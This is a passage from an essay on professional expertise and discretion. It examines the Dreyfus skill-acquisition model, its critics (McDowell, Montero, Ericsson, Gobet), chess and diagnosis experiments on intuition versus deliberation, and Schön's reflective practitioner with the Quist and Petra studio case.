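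In this version, by her second or third year the nurse recognises more features and aspects than she can attend to. She finds the work exhausting and may wonder how anybody masters it. She copes by choosing a plan, or perspective. If she decides to treat a pale patient as someone who may be bleeding, his pulse and blood pressure become important and she can ignore most of the rest. She would like a rule for choosing the plan, but nobody can give her one because situations differ in more ways than anyone could list, so she has to choose without being sure she is right.

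The competent nurse chooses the plan herself, so she feels responsible for what follows. She is elated if the patient recovers, and feels sick if she missed a bleed. A novice who follows a rule and sees the patient get worse can tell herself that her teachers gave her a bad rule.

Dreyfus thinks she cannot improve further without these feelings. Success strengthens the perspective she took and failure inhibits it, and her rules slowly give way to an ability to tell situations apart. A nurse who protects herself by staying detached will not progress beyond competence. Dreyfus considers the opposite view, that beginners need enthusiasm and experts need cool heads. He answers that a beginner may care a great deal about the outcome but has no stake in the choice, because the rule made it for her. He adds that vanity and fear of embarrassment don't help. The learner has to go back over what she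 did, step by step, and absorb it without analysing it.

The proficient nurse no longer chooses a perspective, because one occurs to her. She sees at once that the man may be bleeding but still has to work out what to do. Dreyfus says that responses take longer to learn because there are far more ways of responding to a situation than of seeing it. The expert distinguishes many narrower kinds of situation within "may be bleeding", each with its own response.

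Later versions have a sixth stage, again called mastery. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes it, drawing on a 2021 chapter by Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus. Masters adapt to changes in their field and deliberately experiment to widen their range of intuitive responses. A nurse, for example, might try new ways of handing over patients at the end of a shift. "Mastery" now means nearly the opposite of what it meant in 1980, when a master was someone who had stopped paying conscious attention to her performance.

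### The evidence for the stages

The 1980 report relies mostly on skilled people's descriptions of their own experience. For language learning, the brothers adapted the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of how he learned to improvise jazz. They took the chess material from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and the flying material from instruction manuals and interviews with pilots. They don't say how many pilots they interviewed.

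They defended this method by arguing that laboratory experiments remove the familiar surroundings on which skill depends. They gave the example of judges who followed published guidelines when setting bail and passing sentence in the laboratory. Researchers who watched the judges in court found that they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The brothers concluded that experience had taught the judges to trust experts instead of applying rules. The brothers may be right, but a judge who accepts a probation officer's recommendation is not using much intuition of his own.

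The report also cites an experiment in which 24 people tested rules of the form "if p, then q". In one version they imagined that they were sorting post and had to pick which of four envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two chose correctly, but only seven did when the rule was about arbitrary symbols. This is good evidence that people reason better about familiar things. It doesn't show that they had stopped using rules, since the postal task was to apply one.

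In a later test, Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at a rate of about one a second. According to Dreyfus, Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, which shows that a master can play fluently while his attention is elsewhere. But the test involved only one player, and Dreyfus doesn't give the score. He also reports no games that Kaplan played at the same speed without adding, so the test doesn't show how much better Kaplan would have played with his full attention.

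The main evidence on professional work is the American nursing scholar Patricia Benner's *From Novice to Expert* (1984). Her team interviewed 21 pairs of nurses, each a new graduate and the experienced nurse supervising her, about patients they had both cared for. They also interviewed or observed 51 experienced nurses, 11 other new graduates and 5 senior students. The nurses worked in six hospitals, and the researchers used the Dreyfus stages to interpret their accounts. Experienced nurses described noticing that a patient was deteriorating before the measurements showed it, much as the night nurse does. Dreyfus also cites Benner's finding that student nurses who avoid emotional involvement stagnate and eventually burn out.

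These interviews are a rich record of how nurses experience their work, but they are weak evidence for the model. Benner compared different people at different points in their careers rather than following the same people through the stages. Involved nurses may also have improved for other reasons, such as taking on more difficult patients. Above all, the experienced nurses counted as experts because of their years of practice and their reputation among colleagues. Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, distinguishes expertise shown by results from expertise based on reputation, and a person can have one without the other. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, in *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance*, notes that early studies of general physicians could not show that those nominated by colleagues as the best were more accurate than undistinguished ones.

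### McDowell and Montero: do experts act without thinking?

Hubert Dreyfus went further than his brother's account of learning required, arguing in a series of exchanges with John McDowell from 2005 that an absorbed expert does not use concepts or act for reasons. A chess master, he wrote, may be unable to explain an intuitive move because no explanation exists. He declared that "the enemy of expertise is thought". One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to think about his simple throws to first base and could no longer make them reliably.

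McDowell replied that concepts are at work throughout human perception and action, including action performed without stopping to think. He accepted that Knoblauch threw badly because he stood back and tried to direct his own arm. But this shows only that one kind of thinking interferes. When Knoblauch was throwing well, he still knew what he was doing and could have said what it was.

McDowell sees no conflict between this position and his earlier denial that a code could capture what a kind person knows, because a person can act on a concept without following a rule. If the ward manager asks the night nurse why she rang, the nurse can say that the man was getting worse. "Getting worse" is a concept, and it gives a reason for ringing even though it isn't based on a list of criteria.

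Dreyfus answered that being able to describe an action afterwards doesn't show that the description helped produce it. People can also describe how they walk. He has a point, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the matter. But P2 doesn't depend on the answer, since McDowell can accept that practitioners never state their skill *fully*. McDowell's view also suits employers better, because they will want to be able to ask experts for their reasons.

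Barbara Montero, a philosopher who once danced ballet professionally, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think while they perform and do well because of it. In an earlier paper, she and the chess master Cory Evans applied this to chess. Gobet reports their view that strong players consciously use rules of thumb. Some are crude, like "control the centre", while others are as specific as where to place a rook after a particular opening. A player can give reasons even for a sudden intuition, such as that she recognised a well-known attack and knew that a sacrifice wins in positions of that type.

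Rousse and Scapini say that the model can answer such critics, and they point to the 2021 chapter for the full reply. Its main point is that the model's claims about unthinking action cover only familiar situations in which nothing is going wrong. Their own account gives thought a large role everywhere else. They define judgment as a reflective ability that includes grasping *why* things are going well or badly, and they say that good coaches can put much of it into words, though never all. This answers Montero by accepting much of what she says.

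Another reason to doubt that experts can always give their reasons is that they can be sincerely wrong about their own thinking. Gobet describes a study in which chess players looked for the best move in a position that had both a familiar solution and a better but unusual one. They all found the familiar one. The researchers then asked them to look for something better. The players said they were doing so, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar solution. Likewise, the reasons the night nurse gives the ward manager in the morning might not be the ones she acted on.

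### Ericsson: practice or experience?

Ericsson, whose research on violinists made the term "deliberate practice" famous, objected to the idea that people become experts by accumulating experience. Deliberate practice is effortful training that targets a specific weakness and includes feedback. A pianist practises deliberately when she repeats four difficult bars at half speed while a teacher corrects her, but not when she plays through a piece she knows. On this view, the smooth performance that the Dreyfus brothers admired is typical of everyday skills such as driving, in which most people stop improving once they are good enough. *Expert intuition* estimates that the most elite performers need ten years or roughly 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, and adds that experience alone does not guarantee expertise.

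Rousse and Scapini reply that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They say the model can include deliberate practice, because experts who want to keep learning do step back from smooth performance into effortful work. But the model would then have to drop Stuart Dreyfus's advice that learners let their mistakes sink in *without* analysing them, since deliberate practice consists mostly of analysing mistakes.

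The question matters to anyone who grants discretion based on years of service. The night nurse has fifteen years of experience, but on a busy ward she may seldom learn what happened to the patients she worried about, and nobody has her practise one part of her work repeatedly, as a musician might repeat four bars.

### Gobet: chunks, templates and search

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess, accepts that experts have intuition but explains it differently. In the theory he developed with Herbert Simon, players learn "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that they perceive as a unit. Chunks that recur often grow into "templates", which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A player takes about eight seconds to learn a new chunk and two seconds to add to an old one. With practice, she links chunks to actions, as in "if there is an open line, put a rook on it". Recognising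 the pattern then brings the move to mind, though she may be unable to say why.

This is a kind of rule, though the player may never have been conscious of it. If the theory is right, experts still use rules, but they have acquired an enormous number of them in a form they can't state. A computer program that Gobet built on the theory used 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster. It took 62 per cent of its candidate moves from templates, 23 per cent from chunks and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb.

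The two theories are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert can distinguish about 100,000 types of position, and he says that each type comes to have its own response. But he denies that the expert recognises a position by assembling it from parts. He mentions a brain-imaging study in which amateurs and grandmasters showed activity in different regions during play. The researchers thought that the grandmasters were retrieving chunks, and Dreyfus objected that the images show a difference but not what it consists of. He is right, but the images don't support his own account any better than theirs.

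Gobet's more damaging criticism is that the model ignores how much experts calculate. In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet (2018) called it "at variance with empirical data and indeed common sense". When de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, all of them examined sequences of moves and replies.

Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, answered that this was a caricature. *Mind over Machine* says, in its best-known sentence, that experts don't solve problems or make decisions *when things are proceeding normally*, and it goes on to discuss experts who are unsure and deliberate. A master may calculate a line of moves to reach a position that she can then judge intuitively. They also thought that chess was a special case, since a player can picture a future position as completely as the one in front of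 her. A nurse can't picture a patient's condition six hours ahead that completely. Strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so calculation cannot be crucial.

Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, was not satisfied, because the book also says that an expert's deliberation does not require calculation, and it does not explain when experts calculate and when they don't. De Groot's players also searched in an entirely normal position that reminded several of them of openings they knew. Gobet's argument is stronger on chess. But the point about patients is fair, so evidence from chess probably exaggerates how much other professionals calculate.

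### Do strong players gain from more thinking time?

If expert skill is nearly all recognition, strong chess players should play almost as well when they have little time to think. De Groot's results suggest that recognition accounts for most of their skill. The world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, and the best players did not search through many more moves than other experts.

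Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight opponents at once and so had much less time per move than they did. He performed only slightly below his tournament standard. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2682 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. For comparison, grandmasters in a later experiment averaged 2506.

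Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often the same top grandmasters blundered at two speeds of play. They used a computer to find every move that was worse than the best available by at least the value of a pawn and a half. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes a move, 6.85 with less than thirty seconds, and 7.63 when they also had to play without seeing the board. For someone who plays 40 moves a game, this is roughly one blunder every five games at the slow speed and one every three or four at the fast speed.

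Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters. Gobet pointed out that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their time while their blunders rose by only 36.5 per cent, which is hard to explain if their strength comes from search. He also warned that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide most games at this level. Both sides accept that the extra time helped.

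Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, measured how much chess players' moves improve with deliberation. They gave players tactical problems with a clear best move, then used a computer to compare the move each player first preferred with the one they chose after further thought. Experts and weaker players both improved significantly, on easy and hard problems.

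Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues found a possible exception among grandmasters. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), they asked 34 chess players to choose a move immediately, then to name other moves worth considering, and then to pick the best of these. The players named about three moves on average, often chose the first, and tended to name their moves in declining order of quality. Time pressure made most of them play worse but had no detectable effect on the grandmasters. With only about ten players in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the grandmasters.

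Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them below that level. This time the first move that players thought of was not clearly better than the later ones. But their considered choices were no better than their intuitive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Moxley and colleagues found. The choice of positions may explain the difference. Two of the four in the new study called for long-term planning, where a few more minutes of calculation helps less, and the players were especially prone to error in tactical positions under time pressure.

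Even fast chess may not be pure intuition. Players who are good at slow chess tend to be good at speed chess too, and researchers have taken this as a sign that both depend on recognition. That inference assumes that speed chess leaves no time to calculate. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes this assumption and finds that stronger players also calculate more accurately. The masters who keep their level at ten seconds a move may also be calculating, though this is less likely for Kaplan, who was adding numbers while he played.

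How much a player gains from skill or time also depends on the position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a computer to judge chess players' decisions. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the study found a position's difficulty, estimated from the share of available moves that were blunders, can predict errors better than the player's skill or the time on the clock. Professionals ask for discretion in cases that rules do not settle. If many of these cases are also difficult, experienced professionals may err in them more often than their general record suggests.

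### What the model implies for discretion

*Mind over Machine* warns that when an expert consciously calculates, this "produces regression to the skill of the novice or, at best, the competent performer". Rules imposed from outside would presumably have the same effect. If so, a hospital that made its nurses follow a list of thresholds would harm the work of its most experienced nurses the most, because a nurse with fifteen years of learning would perform like a student.

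The model also gives a reason to allow people discretion before they are experts. A competent nurse improves by choosing a plan and living with the result, so she cannot become an expert on a ward that never lets her choose. The 1980 report similarly warned trainers that sophisticated aids can improve performance at one stage while preventing the learner from reaching the next. But a nurse's mistakes while learning can harm her patients, so this is an argument for supervised discretion and not for professional autonomy.

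The evidence weighs against the claim about regression. Kaplan's games suggest that an expert can do without calculation, but not that calculation harms her. In most of the experiments on thinking time, experts played better when they could calculate, and Raab and colleagues found no difference. A rule that makes the nurse take a full set of readings before she rings would therefore not turn her back into a student. The model does give a reason to oppose a rule that replaces her judgment, such as one that forbids her to ring while the readings are normal, because it discards whatever she has recognised. A hospital can avoid this and still keep its thresholds by requiring a call when the readings cross them and allowing her to ring at other times.

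P2 remains well supported after the debate. Gobet, the model's harshest critic, agrees that experts recognise situations quickly and often cannot say how, and he has a detailed theory of why. His theory also suggests that they may be following rules without knowing it, so their inability to explain how they do it does not prove that they have stopped using rules.

The model gives much less support to P3, the claim that this skill is more reliable than rules or less experienced overseers. Stuart Dreyfus writes that an expert "just does what normally works and, of course, it normally works". He can say "of course" because he counts people as experts only if their responses succeed. The model therefore describes what reliable intuition is like for someone who has it, but not how to identify that person. A nurse whose habits nobody has ever checked could be as quick to ring and as sure of herself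 as an expert. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to compare her calls with what happened to the patients.

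## Schön's reflective practitioner

The Dreyfus brothers described practitioners who have learned to act well without deliberating. Donald Schön, an American philosopher who taught urban studies and education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more interested in what practitioners do when a learned response doesn't work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he argued that good professionals often think about what they are doing while doing it, and that this thinking is a kind of experiment. Kinsella (2007), in *Technical rationality in Schön's reflective practice*, reports that Michael Eraut, an education researcher who criticised Schön, called *The Reflective Practitioner* the most quoted recent book on professional expertise. She adds that the British Department of Health made reflective practice an essential part of nurses' continuing training in 1999.

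### Technical rationality

Schön argued against what he called technical rationality, the view that professional practice is the application of scientific theory to given problems. In the chapter *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) borrows a clear statement of this view from Edgar Schein, who divided professional knowledge into three layers. The first is basic science. The second is applied science, which is derived from basic science and supplies procedures for diagnosing and solving everyday problems. The third consists of the skills and attitudes that a practitioner needs when dealing with clients.

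Physiologists find out how the body responds to losing blood, clinical researchers turn their findings into thresholds for pulse and blood pressure, and a hospital night nurse takes the readings. On this view, her fifteen years of experience have only made her better at applying what other people discovered. Schön remarked that anyone who accepts the ranking will be uneasy about calling such skill knowledge.

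Universities built the same order into their courses. American medical schools taught sciences such as physiology and pathology for the first two years and clinical work afterwards. The sociologist Nathan Glazer also used this order to rank whole professions. He called medicine and law "major" because each has a fixed end, such as health or winning the case, and researchers can find out which means best achieve it. He called social work and teaching "minor" because people disagree about what they are for.

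Schön traced technical rationality to positivism, the nineteenth-century doctrine that empirical science is the only source of positive knowledge about the world. Positivists had trouble classifying practical knowledge, because it neither describes the world nor belongs to logic or mathematics. They treated it as knowledge of which means lead to which ends. On this view, once people agree on an end, experiments can answer the question "How ought I to act?"

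Schön saw a place for research-based knowledge in practice, though some readers have taken him to be hostile to research. He accepted, for example, that a nutritionist who finds a diet short of the nutrient lysine can simply recommend a supplement that contains it. Kinsella concludes that he was challenging inflated ideas of how much practical work research-based knowledge can do, without discarding that knowledge. That seems right, since he wanted to keep technical problem solving but place it within a wider kind of inquiry.

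### Setting the problem

Technical rationality assumes that the professional already knows what the problem is. In Schön's example, once planners have decided which road to build, engineers can work out how best to build it. But the planners have no technique for making that decision, which involves a muddle of geography, money and politics. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, they face another muddle.

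Problem setting means turning such a muddle into a problem that someone could solve. The practitioner decides what to pay attention to, what would count as an improvement and which means she may use. Schön called the resulting way of seeing a situation a frame. The night nurse's protocol already frames her patient as a surgical patient who may be developing a complication. He might instead be quiet because he is frightened, or because his wife told him something upsetting that evening, and the nurse can't tell from his blood pressure which of these possibilities to consider.

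This is a further argument for P1. Hart saw that a rule's words can be unclear when someone applies it. Schön's difficulty comes earlier, because someone has to decide what sort of problem they face before they can apply any rule. The social worker who must choose between mental health law and community care law faces this difficulty, and she would still face it if either statute were drafted more clearly.

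Schön compared professional work to a landscape with high, hard ground and a swamp. Practitioners can use research-based techniques on the high ground, but the problems there are often relatively unimportant to clients and society. The problems people care about most are in the swamp, where situations are confusing and nobody agrees on the goals.

An ophthalmologist told Schön that 80 or 85 per cent of his patients had complaints that weren't "in the book". Kinsella, like many others, repeats the figure of 85 per cent as if it covered professional practice in general, but the ophthalmologist was estimating only his own caseload. A nurse giving vaccinations, for example, presumably spends nearly all her time on Schön's high ground rather than in the swamp.

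### Knowing-in-action and reflection

Schön calls the skill in smooth, routine performance *knowing-in-action*. A tightrope walker's know-how, for example, is in the way she crosses the wire, and she need not have consulted a plan first. The idea owes much to Ryle and Polanyi, whom Schön cites, and it supports P2 in the same way as their ideas do. He adds that professionals acquire this skill by seeing many variations on a few types of case, so that fewer and fewer cases surprise them.

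*Reflection-in-action* starts when something surprises a practitioner, who then rethinks how they have framed the problem and tries a new approach while still dealing with it. Schön's favourite illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who asked children to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar. Some of the blocks had a weight hidden at one end. Nearly all the six- and seven-year-olds tried to balance every block at its middle, and the weighted ones fell off. Some children then tried the same blocks at the middle again, even more carefully, and decided they were impossible to balance. Others, mostly aged seven or eight, began to shift the blocks off centre, first with those that were obviously heavier at one end and later, after many pauses, with the rest. In the end they weighed each block in their hands before placing it.

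The children who gave up had a skill but kept using it after it stopped working. Those who succeeded revised the original idea behind it, which one child put as "things always balance in the middle", and they didn't need words to revise it. Schön points out that the psychologists introduced the term "theories", and that a child may have had only a feel for the blocks.

Reflection-in-action can be slow, as long as it happens within what Schön calls the *action-present*, the period in which action can still make a difference. This may be a few seconds for a lawyer questioning a witness, or months in an antitrust case. Schön describes an ophthalmologist whose patient had both glaucoma and an inflammation of the eye, and the treatment for each made the other worse. He stopped all treatment and waited. The glaucoma disappeared, which showed that the drugs had caused it, and the inflammation continued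 in a milder form. He then gave very small doses, aiming only to get the man back to work. This was still reflection-in-action, though slow, because the patient remained in his care.

*Reflection-on-action* is thinking about an action afterwards. Smith (2001), in *Donald Schon (Schön)*, gives the examples of writing up notes and talking a case through with a supervisor.

The night nurse might do all of these things. She uses knowing-in-action when she takes the man's pulse while thinking about something else. She has assumed that he is quiet because he is sleepy, but when she wakes him properly he can't remember his wife's visit. Her reflection-in-action begins when she drops that assumption and looks for a cause of confusion, such as an infection. Her reflection-on-action comes a week later, when she tells a senior colleague that she should have woken him at midnight, and it can help only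 later patients.

### Quist and Petra

Schön's fullest example comes from an architecture school. Petra, a student, is designing an elementary school for a sloping site, and Quist, who teaches the studio, spends about twenty minutes reviewing her drawings. Schön (1983) prints and analyses their conversation in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*. Schon and Wiggins explain in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* that Roger Simmonds observed the real studio for a study of architectural education in the mid-1970s and invented the names Quist and Petra.

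Petra is stuck because she wanted the building to follow the shape of the land, but when she tried pushing its outline into the slope, it didn't fit. She has done better with the classrooms. The six she started with were too small to do much with, so she joined them in pairs to make three L-shaped blocks. This also puts the first grade next to the second, the third next to the fourth and the fifth next to the sixth.

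Quist lays tracing paper over Petra's sketch and draws as he talks. He thinks the site is too "screwy" to give the building any order, so she must impose her own. "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary," he tells her, because she can always break it open later. He takes the discipline from her L-shapes, which suggest a set of parallel lines. Petra had been asking what shape of building would suit the slope, and Quist reframes the problem as how to make a chosen geometry work on it.

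As a trial move, he sets the three blocks into the hillside like steps. The ground falls at most 15 feet across them, so the levels can be up to 5 feet apart.

He then notices things in the drawing that he had not set out to produce. Five feet is about the height of the tallest pupil, so the places where two levels meet could become nooks for children. The steps need retaining walls, which is a new problem, but the walls would also mark the boundaries between levels. A gallery behind the classrooms could be a kind of garden. If the kindergarten moves to one side, the administration offices probably have to move too.

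These discoveries change Quist's judgment of the design. The gallery had been a passage in Petra's plan, but he extends it so that people can look down from it, likes what he sees, and decides that "in a very minor way, that is the major thing". He now judges the other parts by whether they suit the gallery and the stepped classrooms. He calls one position for the administration offices "horrible" because it would spoil the whole idea, so he moves them. He also notices that the new arrangement "works slightly with the contours", which partly solves the problem he had told Petra to drop.

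Near the end, Petra describes tacit knowledge when she says that she can look at a shape and know it is wrong, but finds it very hard to work out why. Quist has given her some of the reasons, though he never explains how he knew so quickly that the site was a bad place to start.

Schön's explanation is that Quist has probably seen many similar sites. Schön compares Quist to a chess master who has a feel for certain arrangements of pieces. This makes the episode a less pure case of reflection than it first appears, because Quist might have recognised a familiar type of problem and then looked a few moves ahead, as Gobet says chess masters do.

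### What makes this an experiment

Schön describes Quist as having a conversation with the situation, in which the situation "talks back". The metaphor means that Quist's moves have consequences he did not choose, and he changes his next move because of them.

Each move is a small experiment ("what if I put this here?"), and together the moves test the frame, which could have failed on this site as Petra's did. Quist can choose the parallel lines, but not how far the ground falls. If it fell by only 6 feet, the levels would be 2 feet apart and there would be no nooks, and if it fell by 30 feet, they would be 10 feet apart, with cliffs between them.

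Schön says that a designer judges a move by asking whether he likes its consequences, whether it fits what his earlier moves committed him to, and what new problems or opportunities it creates. In a later chapter, Schön adds tests for the frame as a whole. The practitioner should be able to solve the problem he has set and should like the result, which should be coherent and fit his fundamental values and theories. The frame should also keep the inquiry moving by leaving him something further to try.

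These standards are looser than a scientist's. A scientist has to count a failed prediction against her hypothesis. Schön's practitioner wants to improve the situation as well as understand it, so he can count a move as a success if he likes its unintended results. For example, Quist did not predict the nooks that his geometry produced, but they count in its favour.

A practitioner who is easily pleased will therefore seldom fail. Quist decides for himself that the nooks are nice, though no child has ever used one. Schön lists twelve kinds of consideration that architects use to judge designs, and notes that one of them, cost, never comes up in the conversation. Digging three classrooms into a hillside and holding them there with retaining walls must be expensive, and a school board would probably have raised the cost.

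### The reflective contract

At the end of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön draws a conclusion about authority that allows the school board a role. Under the traditional contract between professional and client, the professional promises to do competent work and act in the client's interest. In return, the client accepts the professional's authority and follows his advice. The professional is presumed to know, and has to behave as if he does even when he is unsure.

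Schön proposed a *reflective contract* instead. The practitioner still promises competent work but gives up his claim to unquestioned expertise. He helps the client understand his advice and the reasons for it, admits when he is uncertain, and lets the client challenge him. The client agrees to speak up when she is confused or disagrees, and to judge his competence by what he achieves rather than taking it on trust.

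The proposal follows from what Schön says about problem setting. Setting a problem involves choosing ends, which science doesn't settle, and the client often knows things about her own situation that the professional doesn't. She can therefore contribute to a decision what his training doesn't cover. A frame can also look perfectly coherent to the professional who made it, and a client's objection may give him the surprise he needs to rethink it.

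The reflective contract changes the argument from tacit expertise. Under P4, others should leave a decision to whoever has the more reliable judgment about it. Schön accepts that professionals may have the better judgment on many points and lets them keep their discretion, but he denies that their better judgment entitles them to exercise it without involving others. The night nurse may still decide to ring the doctor, but under a reflective contract she should also explain her worry to the patient's wife, and listen if the wife says that he always goes quiet in hospitals.

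This takes time, and not every client wants it. A frightened patient may prefer a doctor who seems certain, and an unconscious patient cannot question the doctor. Clients may also defer out of habit, even if the professional says they welcome questions. Petra never disputes Quist's frame, and he cuts her off when she starts to explain what she has learned.

The Dreyfus expert could not easily enter into such a contract. She normally sees what to do and does it without deliberating, and Hubert Dreyfus thought there might be no reasons behind her action for her to report. Her clients would have to rely on her record. Schön's practitioner may know no more than she does, but Schön expects him to make some of his tacit understanding explicit, criticise it and discuss it.

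Schön and the Dreyfus brothers agree about most routine work. Schön's knowing-in-action closely resembles the Dreyfus expert's fluency, and the brothers allowed that experts deliberate when things are not proceeding normally. They disagree about whether fluency is safe. Stuart Dreyfus treats it as what a learner hopes to reach, but Schön warns that a practitioner can "overlearn" what she knows. She stops noticing whatever doesn't fit her categories, and explains failures away with labels such as "problem tenant" or "rebellious child". Her work may still feel to her as smooth as an expert's. She has no way to correct herself because she blames other people for the failures, just as the children who kept putting weighted blocks on the bar at the middle blamed the blocks.

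### Is there time, and is the idea clear?

Smith quotes Eraut's objection that when decisions have to be rapid, "the scope for reflection is extremely limited". A teacher facing thirty children can't stop to reconsider how she has framed the situation each time one of them speaks. Quist, by contrast, has twenty minutes to sketch, and the building doesn't change while he thinks.

Schön could answer that he never required reflection to be fast. The action-present, the period in which action can still make a difference, may last several hours for the nurse at three in the morning. He also thought people can reflect during pauses in fast work, as a tennis player does between shots. This is a fair reply for the nurse, and even for the teacher, who can try a different explanation after lunch.

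But the reply makes the concept harder to pin down. If reflection-in-action can go on for months, a lawyer who spends a weekend thinking about last week's hearing is reflecting in action on the case and on action about the hearing. Schön's own examples don't separate the two consistently. One of his examples of reflection-in-action is a group of teachers at MIT who watched a videotape of two boys playing a game that had already finished. From behind a screen, one boy told the other how to arrange some coloured blocks. The teachers thought the second boy couldn't follow directions. Then a researcher noticed that the first boy had told him to take a green square when there were no green squares, so the second boy had done rather well with impossible instructions. In *Bringing Design to Software*, however, a designer who stops to think back over her project is reflecting *on* action, even if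 she then reframes the design.

The distinction between reflection-in-action and reflection-on-action holds if it depends on whether the thinking can still change the case. This means the nurse reflects in action until her patient recovers or dies, whereas the teachers were reflecting on action. Eraut's criticism then applies only to the fastest decisions, where practitioners have to rely on knowing-in-action.

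Smith quotes a different complaint from Virginia Richardson, that reflective practice is "a descriptive concept, quite empty of content". It describes how a practitioner frames a situation but not which frames are good. A prison guard who reframes a sullen inmate as a threat to security is reflecting in action as much as a guard who reframes him as ill. Schön's tests exclude frames that produce only dead ends, but not frames that suit the practitioner and harm the client. The reflective contract is meant to deal with these, but it works only if the client is in a position to object.

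### How good is Schön's evidence?

Schön argued mainly from cases, and nearly all of them are successes. An investment banker told him about a day spent at one of the largest banks in Latin America. Its figures were satisfactory, but he had a nagging feeling that something was wrong, and he realised that the bankers had treated him with far more deference than his position deserved. He gave the bank no new business, and some months later it went bankrupt. The story shows someone working out the basis of a hunch in time to act on it, but it can't show that his hunches were reliable, because a banker who had turned down a sound client might never have found out and would have had no story to tell.

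Quist's case is better documented, since Schön could print what Quist said. But it is one conversation, and Schön never compares Quist's design with one by an architect who worked differently. He also admits that Quist shows no sign of detecting errors in his own work. Smith also reports complaints that nobody has worked out the psychology of reflection-in-action and that Schön didn't examine his own method. Smith answers that practitioners recognise themselves in the idea and can describe how they think on their feet. This is weak support, because the chess players in the eye-movement study sincerely described a search they weren't making.

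Schön's ideas were popular but not much tested. Ullmark (2011), in *Research and Design Practice*, writes that design researchers had discussed them a great deal without questioning their basis. Kinsella thinks the book appealed to practitioners partly because it described the mess they met every day. She had been relieved to see it described when she was a newly qualified occupational therapist. The mess was real, but her relief doesn't show that reflecting on it improves decisions.

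### Experiments on diagnosis

Medical researchers have come closer to testing that claim, because they can write up a patient's case with a known diagnosis and count how many doctors get it right. Sílvia Mamede, a Brazilian physician and education researcher, and her colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but that are missing. She names the diagnoses she would consider if the first were wrong, makes the same lists for each, and ranks them all.

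In *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte gave 16 written cases to 42 doctors training in internal medicine in Brazil. Each doctor diagnosed half the cases by first impression and half by deliberate reflection. Reflection made no difference on simple cases, but it improved diagnosis on complex, unusual ones. This fits Schön's view that routine skill is enough only for routine cases.

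Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) then tried to mislead doctors, in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy*. They asked 18 first-year and 18 second-year trainees in the Netherlands to judge whether the diagnoses attached to six cases were correct. The trainees then gave quick diagnoses for eight new cases, four of which looked like cases they had just seen but had different causes. The second-year trainees averaged 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the other four. The first-years did not show this drop, perhaps because, with less experience, they were less likely to recognise the resemblance. The trainees' scores on the look-alikes improved after they went back over those cases with deliberate reflection.

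The ability to see a new case as similar to an old one, which the Dreyfus brothers and Gobet admire, misled the second-years. But the trainees always reflected on cases they had already read, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at them again.

Geoffrey Norman, a Canadian researcher on medical reasoning, and colleagues including Sherbino doubted that slowing down helps. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), they gave the same 20 computer-based cases to about 200 second-year trainees at three Canadian medical schools. They told one year's group to work quickly and the next year's to be careful, thorough and reflective. The second group took about 20 seconds longer per case, but both groups got about 45 per cent of the diagnoses right.

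The researchers did not assign trainees to the groups at random, but successive years at the same schools probably didn't differ enough to hide a large benefit. Reconsidering a diagnosis may not help much either. In another study from Norman's group, *Taking a Second Look Is Not Enough* (2015), trainees could revise their first diagnoses, but they changed fewer than one in ten, and their average accuracy barely rose.

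Differences between the studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. Norman's trainees were told to be careful, and could have spent their extra 20 seconds rereading the case with the same diagnosis in mind. Mamede's had to write down the evidence against their first diagnosis and list alternatives. This is closer to what Schön meant by reflection, because it forces the doctor to try another frame. Mamede also found the benefits in cases that were unusual or designed to mislead, so a study of ordinary cases could easily miss them.

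None of these experiments fully captures reflection-in-action. A written case doesn't change when a doctor acts on it, so she cannot stop the drugs to see what happens, as the ophthalmologist did. The experiments also don't test the reflective contract, because no patient is there to disagree with her.

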